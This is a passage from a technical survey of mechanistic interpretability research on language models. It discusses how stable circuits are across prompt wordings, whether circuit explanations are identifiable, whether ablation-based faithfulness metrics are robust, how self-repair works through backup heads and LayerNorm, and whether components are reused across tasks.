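Exact agreement is a strict standard because a neuron can have several types, and all of them must match. The threshold for a label is 0.6, so a neuron that matches a rule with a score of 0.61 in code and 0.59 in equations gets the label only in code. The average overlap between a neuron's types in two forms was 0.75, much higher than the rate of exact agreement. But the types are broad, so a neuron that switched from results of 150–180 to results of 300–330 would keep the type "range of the result". The labels therefore show that neurons' roles are related across forms, but not that each neuron follows the same rule.

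The study covers only late MLP neurons at the last token and leaves attention heads and earlier layers intact. Those parts have to find the numbers and the operation in a paragraph or a line of code, and they may well differ between forms. Naganna and colleagues cite Mamidanna and colleagues, who found a small set of attention connections that carries the numbers to the last token in simple prompts but fails on word problems and code. A model could therefore have separate circuits for reading different forms of a problem and a shared one for producing the answer.

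### Rewording an instruction and renaming its labels

Developers often ask one language model to grade the output of another, and the grade can depend on the format of the question. For example, Gemma-3-12B gave two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits behind such judgements.

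To measure how much circuits vary by chance, they split each set of prompts into two random halves, found a circuit with each half, and repeated this ten times. They also found circuits with two altered versions of the prompts. In the first, they reworded only the instruction, so that "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". In the second, they also renamed the field labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table gives edge overlap for circuits of 100 edges:

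| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| **Average** | **0.65** | **0.62** | **0.42** |

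On average, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did. The individual rows are less consistent, and for the similarity task rewording had a clearly larger effect in both models. The baseline is also somewhat too low, because each half contains fewer prompts than the full set and so gives a noisier circuit.

Renaming the labels had a larger effect. It lowered the overlap to roughly the 0.24–0.49 that Feldhus and colleagues found between two different judging tasks. The two kinds of change should be reported separately, because averaging them would overstate the effect of ordinary rewording and understate the effect of renaming the labels. But the version with new labels also rephrased the question, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. Feldhus and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit found with the old labels still works with the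 new ones.

To test transfer between output formats, they recorded the activations of components shared by the rating and yes-or-no circuits on a prompt that deserved the top rating. They then inserted those activations into a yes-or-no prompt that should get "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to "Yes" in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked 97% of the time on the similarity task but at most about 5% on the other four.

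The researchers think the judgement is shared, but that later parts specific to each format often fail to pass it on. They acknowledge that the activations may instead depend on the format. A successful transfer is therefore much easier to interpret than a failed one.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that the problem remains even when researchers can check every possible circuit, so it isn't only due to noisy circuit-finding methods. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the standards researchers set.

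They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build this from simpler logical steps, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then assigned logical steps to the neurons in each circuit and kept every assignment that fitted the neurons' activations. This left an average of about 536 assignments per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

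Starting from an algorithm didn't single out one explanation. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing an activation had exactly the effect that one of them predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, even though these interchange experiments are a stricter test than measuring faithfulness.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

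These counts don't carry over directly to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a circuit has few chances to fail. The count can also include circuits that differ by only one dispensable connection. Language tasks have far more inputs on which a bad explanation could fail, but language models also have far more components from which to build one. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should explain why.

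*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that if two sets of edges in a transformer overlap little and contribute almost the same thing to the output, then each gives a circuit that preserves the model's accuracy. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist, so researchers have to test by experiment whether a given model contains them.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if a researcher only wants to predict or control the model. Having several is a much bigger problem for the claim that a model has switched algorithms, because two explanations can differ even when the computation is the same.

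Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by testing only whether two models use the same method, without identifying the method. Sun and Toneva (2026) do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They alter the components outside each model's circuit to create variants that should work the same way as the original. If the two models share a method, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other model as to its own original.

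Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count. On the IOI task, agreement was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families. Sun and Toneva compared models, but the test could also be useful for comparing two wordings of a prompt, although it would still need a circuit to start from.

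### How the score depends on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how researchers run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test. They varied whether they ablated whole components or single edges, whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and whether they treated token positions separately. For the same circuit, some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

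A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit does badly.

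Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to account for that as well as for which name it is. Miller and colleagues tested three circuit-finding methods on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit because the reference circuit was based on zero ablation, while the methods replaced activations with values from other prompts. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the ablation methods matched.

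### Telling a real shift from an empty one

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for deciding whether a new wording changes the mechanism or only the circuit that a method happens to find:

1. **Fix the test.** Use the same ablation, score, circuit size and number of prompts for both wordings. Evaluate single edges, and look at the spread across prompts as well as the average.
2. **Measure the split-half baseline.** Find circuits with separate random halves of the prompts for each wording. If circuits from different wordings overlap as much as circuits from the same wording, the edges give no evidence of a shift. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, keeping only the edges that appear in most of them.
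3. **Test cross-transfer.** Run each circuit on the other wording and compare it with the circuit found for that wording. If both do well, the difference in edges is probably empty. If only one transfers, the other may just be incomplete, so repeat the test with larger circuits.
4. **Interchange activations.** Copy an activation from one wording into the other, using prompts with different right answers, and check whether the answer changes as expected. Do this in layers before the answer can be read out. Swap activations between prompts with the same wording too, to show that the method works there.

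A real shift should produce overlap below the baseline, poor transfer in both directions, and swaps that work within each wording but not between them. It also helps to test the procedure on two mechanisms already known to differ, as Makou and colleagues did.

Rai and colleagues point out that the usual way of finding circuits doesn't check whether a model processes all the prompts for a task in the same way.

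The two groups of agreement sentences in GPT-2 small would be good ones to try the procedure on, because their circuits share almost no edges. A researcher could copy the activation at the last word of "The senators like to watch television shows and", which needs a plural verb, into "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular one. If a swap in a middle layer made the model prefer a plural verb, the two circuits would probably represent number in the same way and differ mainly in how they move it to the last word.

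## Backup heads and self-repair after ablation

Most tests of a circuit rely on ablation and on the assumption that the rest of the model works as before. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that this assumption fails in the IOI circuit. When they ablated all three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%.

After ablating the name movers, they searched again for heads with a direct effect on the answer. They named the eight strongest heads that had no other role in the circuit "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The negative name movers also suppressed the right name less after the ablation, and one of them began to promote it.

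Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the backup heads took over. Ablating the name movers raised the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads therefore already contributed a little before the ablation. *ObserverBench* (2026) also reproduced the backup behaviour by ablating whole groups of heads.

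### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair is the partial recovery of an output after an ablation, because later components change what they do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing what a head contributes with what the model loses:

self-repair = the head's direct effect − the fall in the answer's logit

In a hypothetical example, a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. When researchers ablate it, the logit falls by only 0.5, so self-repair is 1.5. If the logit fell by 2.5, self-repair would be −0.5, because later components depended on the head and now do worse. If the logit rose by 0.3, self-repair would be 2.3, more than the head contributed.

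The formula assumes that whatever replaces the head's output adds nothing to the answer. This is roughly true of resample ablation, which substitutes the head's output on unrelated text. The formula also measures only direct effects. An S-inhibition head works mainly by influencing later heads, so its direct effect is weak evidence of whether the model can replace it.

An answer can stay the same after an ablation without any self-repair. In the invented example of heuristic neurons, the answer was still 158, even though the remaining rules contributed exactly what they had before.

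### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 32-layer version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct next word is "baseball". They ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, and measured how each later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer changed.

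Ablating a layer should lower the logit of the top answer by at least the layer's direct effect, since it also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less, partly because a later attention layer contributed more. When the researchers ablated layer 18 in one example, layer 20 made up some of the loss, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation.

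When McGrath and colleagues ablated middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the repair when they ablated earlier layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show that ablation can give the same result for very different designs. Suppose an early component adds 2 to a logit. In one design, a later component cancels whatever the early one adds, so the total is 0 with or without the early component. In another, the later component adds 2 only when the early one is missing, so the total is always 2. Ablating the early component doesn't change the total in either design, but without ablation, its contribution reaches the output only in the second.

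### Single heads on ordinary text

These experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on general text, in several model families including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. Because each head has a noticeable direct effect on few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

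Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied a great deal from token to token, even for the same head. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, yet they did not predict how much ablating it would change the logit. On some tokens, the right answer's logit rose after the ablation. A rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" would therefore be wrong for most heads and most tokens. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

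### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

The simplest mechanism involves no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If the replacement adds nothing to the answer, then

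change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so self-repair is 0.29, although no later head or neuron has changed its behavior. A 2% change in the scale makes up for more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit.

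For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation could raise the logit of the right answer even when the head had been helping. Only LayerNorm comes after that head, so no other component could have caused the increase.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also describe this as 30% of self-repair, but the two are equal only if the repair is complete. They had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, so they treat the number as a rough guide. The share also depends on the experiment. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm scale fixed in the IOI task, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

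### Neurons and heads that suppress the answer

Some self-repair happens because a component stops lowering the answer's logit. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to that logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If researchers remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is again 1.5, but no other component has replaced the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

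Researchers found that a few neurons often do much of the self-repair. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many other neurons changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out. The important neurons also differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens, so researchers can't make a fixed list of the neurons that repair a given head.

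Attention heads can do the same thing, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain how one of them works. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers. On ordinary text, it follows these steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
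3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes room for "war".

When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained. The head improves the model's predictions overall, partly by making it less overconfident. In the IOI task, it makes the right answer less likely because that answer is a copied name.

Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less copying to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues did this, the two main negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads work differently. They raise the logit of the name they attend to, and they attend to it more when the name movers are no longer copying it. It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to. Most of them hardly changed when the researchers removed the direction representing the correct name from their inputs.

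### Opposition between layers in normal runs

Suppression is also common without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.

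The next layer also adjusted to the strength of what it received. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the model. Across all the tests, the response changed gradually and nearly linearly, starting from opposition, although the removal result alone would suggest a backup. GPT-2 is one of the two model families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain why the backup heads in GPT-2 small take over.

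In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the broader claim that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the activation of these core neurons in steps and measured how much other components contributed at each step.

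They describe each step as a dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. For the true statement, 6 is a dose of +1, the halfway value of 4 is a dose of 0, and 2 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the value for the false statement. If the two activations were 5 and 3, zero would be a dose of −4. So zero ablation does more than remove the information, by an amount that depends on the prompt. This may explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

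If a component switches on only when the core signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions were close to a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

For instance, a component with a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −1 subtracts 0.5 from the answer in a normal run, adds 0.5 at dose 0, and adds 1.5 at dose −1. A counterweight is any component with a negative slope. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the components' contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, and all of them were counterweights.

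Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to LayerNorm. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of about 30%, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, but swapping in the value from a matching false statement doesn't necessarily do so.

The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that all self-repair comes from components opposing the answer less. A head with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing in a normal run and takes over in proportion to what is lost. Most people would call that head a backup, but it also counts as a counterweight. In each of the four models, the neuron that Ahmad and colleagues plotted as their main example did oppose the answer in normal runs. The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit the counterweight description less well, since Gong and colleagues found that the heads' combined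 direct effect in a normal run was positive. Ahmad and colleagues also studied mainly one task, and chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth.

### Finding backups with a second ablation

A backup that does nothing in the intact model is hard to find there. Gong and colleagues prove that it can look exactly like an irrelevant component, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests every head twice:

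1. Ablate each candidate head alone and measure how much the model's output changes.
2. Ablate a set of heads already known to matter, such as the three name movers.
3. With that set still missing, ablate each candidate and measure the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

An invented example shows why the subtraction matters:

| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect after the first removal | Growth |
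|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Head that always matters | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we rank heads using only the intact model, we can't tell the backup head from the irrelevant one. Using only the damaged model doesn't single out the backup either, because the head that always matters ranks first.

Gong and colleagues tested how well different methods find the eight documented backup heads among 141 heads in GPT-2 small. They scored each method by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random backup head above a random other head (0.5 for guessing).

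| Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best standard score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best score taken only after the removal | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct effect on the right name | 0.971 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the model before and after ablation. A gradient-based score used the same way did almost as well, at 0.938. Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by a similar comparison (last row of the table), so the high score of conditional co-ablation partly reflects agreement with an older method based on the same idea. Conditional co-ablation does have the advantage of not requiring the right answer.

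The causal tests are more convincing. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the documented backups and 0.27 for freezing random heads. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40. The method therefore finds heads that respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

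They also tested completeness, the requirement that a circuit should react to damage as the full model does. For each circuit, they measured how much the logit difference fell when they removed the name movers, and compared this with the fall in the full model. A smaller gap is better:

| Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|
| Main circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| With random heads added | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
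| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight largest effects after removal | 0.18 |

The eight heads in the last row gave the smallest gap, but freezing them removed only 0.03 of the logit difference, so they weren't producing the repair. A circuit can therefore score well on this measure by matching the model's response to one kind of damage, even if it doesn't contain the parts that produce that response.

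The evidence is thinner outside GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues used the method on eight other models, from six families, to complete circuits for induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. The heads it chose did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison, in only five. A separate test covered four kinds of mechanism. In 11 of 12 cases, growth in a head's importance agreed with how much repair the head carried, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

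### Dropout and other possible causes

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates heads when a model is in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suspected that it comes from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that a model learns not to depend on any one part. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla self-repairs even though its developers trained it without dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

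Dropout could still affect how much self-repair a model has. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that it may prevent the opposition between neighbouring layers, since the two families without that pattern, GPT-2 and Phi, include models with dropout. They did not test this by training models with and without dropout. McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so favours models that can compensate.

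Rushing and Nanda prefer to explain repair as a side effect of many layers each refining a draft answer in the residual stream. On this view, if a name still needs copying, the next head able to copy it does so. They observed backup heads copying names in normal runs on other text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers usually receive, the backups started copying names in the IOI task as well. This suggests that the two groups do the same job and that the name movers come first.

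The explanation probably doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models don't repair induction heads, although Gong and colleagues' results suggest that some induction heads become more important when others are missing. S-inhibition heads are also hard to explain this way, because they carry out one step of a longer process and don't improve the draft answer directly.

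### Redundancy in normal runs and compensation after ablation

The same amount of self-repair can support different conclusions about how important a head is. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5. If a later neuron normally subtracts 1.5 in response to the head, the head's net contribution is 0.5, and the ablation measured it correctly. If backup heads add 1.5 only when the head is missing, its contribution in a normal run is 2.0, and the ablation understated it by three-quarters. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what the later components contribute in the intact model.

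A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. Self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact contributions. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair is unlikely to hide them, though it can affect borderline cases. They also recommend holding the LayerNorm scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation, to keep the model closer to its normal state.

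Whether a circuit description is complete without backup heads depends on how it will be used. Any full account includes the components that share the work in normal runs and those that normally suppress the answer. A backup that contributes little until another component is damaged matters mainly for predicting what the model will do after damage or editing. For example, if a developer deletes a head to remove a behaviour, another head may restore it.

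A circuit can score well on faithfulness even when such backups are missing. Wang and colleagues built a smaller IOI circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. But when they removed whole classes of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the circuit did much worse.

Redundancy in normal runs is stronger evidence against a single algorithm than compensation after ablation is. In an intact model, the overlapping arithmetic rules all contribute to the same answer but respond to different properties of the numbers, so they may be separate ways of computing it. Several heads that copy the same name may instead all perform the same step. Compensation is even weaker evidence about the normal algorithm, because an ablation can put the model in a state that no text would produce.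 But compensation does show that the same components need not always carry out a given step in an algorithm.

The backup name movers would be evidence of a second algorithm if they selected the name differently from the original name movers. Researchers could test this by removing the original name movers, then replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which the two names have swapped roles. In the intact model, that patch makes GPT-2 small assign a higher probability to the wrong name. If it had the same effect with only the backups left, they would be carrying out the same step, controlled by the same S-inhibition heads.

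## What the evidence means for shared building blocks and for task circuits

The findings about heuristics, prompt wording and self-repair affect two kinds of research target: circuits for single tasks, and building blocks that do the same job in many tasks. The argument against task circuits is:

1. A single circuit can explain a task only if the model handles every example with one mechanism, in the same components.
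2. Models handle different examples of one task with different mechanisms.
3. So "the circuit for the task" may not exist.

The argument against building blocks is:

1. Building blocks can explain a model only if a fairly short list of parts does much of the work and each part keeps its job from task to task.
2. The heuristic neurons in arithmetic are narrow, and some of them matter for only one operator.
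3. So a short list of parts may not explain much.

### Many subgraphs for one task

There is some evidence that models use several mechanisms for one task. In most of the pairs of task versions that Rai and colleagues tested, at least one circuit failed to transfer to the other version. But few pairs failed in both directions, and Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can share a core that accounts for nearly all of their performance. So some tasks probably have more than one mechanism, but there are few clear cases.

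*All Circuits Lead to Rome* makes the more radical claim that a model contains many separate circuits for the same task, all active in normal runs. The researchers trained a program to choose which of GPT-2's edges to keep for the IOI task, then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same edges again. This gave two subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges. In a series of 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared every time.

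These results show that a search can find many different subgraphs that do the task, but not that the model normally uses them all. When the researchers removed the first subgraph, 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges remained. The model then preferred the right name only 46% of the time, about chance, so the second subgraph did not work as a complete backup. Either the 96 missing edges were essential or the rest of the model interfered.

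A search can also find a method that the model doesn't normally use. The smallest subgraph has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. It gets 86.7% of prompts right. McDougall and colleagues showed that this head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. No edge in the subgraph controls where the head attends, so it probably attends equally to every token. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once, which is enough to solve the task. In the full model, the same head attends selectively and makes the right answer less likely.

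### The same tasks in components and in neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both arguments together. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they found the 10% of units that mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the units and once with single neurons, using two scoring methods.

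They then asked how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task circuit, and whether zeroing a task's own circuit hurt it more than zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks:

| Units and scoring method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
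| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and layers were much the same across prompts, but also across tasks. Circuits of neurons were specific to a task but varied greatly between prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, features learned by sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

A bag of heuristics would produce the neuron result. "226 − 68" and "91 − 40" match different rules, so different neurons should matter for them, even if the model combines the rules in the same way each time. Low consistency in which neurons matter is therefore weak evidence that the model has switched to another mechanism.

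The result for heads and layers is also weaker evidence against task circuits than it looks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole layer can damage two tasks that use entirely different neurons in it. The circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

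Other studies have found task-specific heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a group of seven heads that helped with IOI when restored but had no clear effect on any other task tested. Six of the seven belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. *K-MSHC* (2025) found that the strongest heads in Gemma-9B for different pairs of tasks barely overlapped. So heads can be good units for circuits, at least for some tasks.

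### From choosing names to choosing colours

The best-known evidence for shared building blocks comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). They tested whether GPT-2 Medium uses its IOI circuit for a task that looks different. The prompt gives one worked example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

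The model solves the colour task in much the same way as IOI. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the question mentions an object again, and mover heads copy the chosen colour. The main difference is in the step between detection and copying, where inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name in IOI, while "content gatherer" heads point them towards the right object in the colour task.

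Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The IOI circuit also had three inhibition heads and a negative mover head. The colour circuit had three content gatherers instead.

GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours in the question, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

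The rise in accuracy is unsurprising by itself, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong when they changed the heads. Changing only the negative mover raised accuracy to 78.1%, but that head simply makes whatever it attends to less likely. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and this is better evidence because the mover heads responded as they do in IOI, by attending less to the wrong options. The connection between the inhibition heads and the mover heads therefore works in a task where the model wasn't making good use of it.

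Li and Subramani object that a large overlap may only mean that every task needs the same parts. Merullo and colleagues had partly answered this by looking at two less similar tasks. One was to add a later year to complete a range, as in "from the year 1732 to the year 17". Only three of the 18 components in that circuit were also in the IOI circuit, and four were in the colour circuit. The other task was to name a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in its circuit, all mover heads, were in both the IOI and colour circuits. This is roughly what the building-block view predicts, since naming a capital also involves copying information to the end of the prompt but doesn't require the model to find a repeat.

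The overlap shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads still did the same job in the colour task, four as movers and one as a negative mover, even though they weren't among the top ten there. Comparing only the most important heads can therefore miss reuse that testing what each head does would find.

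### Heads that change what they read

The same part can also do different things in two circuits. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using prompts that list which links in a small network are present. For example, a prompt might list the link from A to B as present and the link from B to C as absent, followed by a question about one of them.

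They measured the difference in early activations between questions about the first link and questions about the second. When they added this difference to a prompt that asked about the first link, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered about the second instead. Later heads that had responded mainly to the first link now responded more to the second. How one head influenced another also changed. In Gemma, a description of that influence fitted to the model's current task had 53.6% less error than an average over both tasks, but in Qwen it had only 5.0% less.

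Whether these heads have a stable job depends on how we describe it. They don't always read the link from A to B, but they may always read the link that the question is about. Similarly, a mover head copies a name in one prompt and a colour in another. A building block's job has to leave some details to the rest of the model, and researchers have to specify those details well enough to predict what the block will do in a new task.

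The heuristic neurons raise a different problem because there are thousands of them for each operator. A list that long helps a reader only if the neurons fall into larger groups. Individual neurons can still be reliable parts even when their jobs are narrow, as with a neuron that always responds to results ending in 8. Most of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found are also not tied to a single operator.

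Each argument makes the strongest version of the claim it challenges hard to defend, but doesn't rule the claim out completely. Researchers can instead pursue one of three weaker goals, each of which drops a different assumption.

### An algorithm without fixed components

Researchers could look for a stable series of steps, even if different components carry them out at different times. Backup heads fit this description well if they copy the same name the original heads would have copied.

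*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), provides the most direct evidence for it. They followed the IOI circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model remained good at the task.

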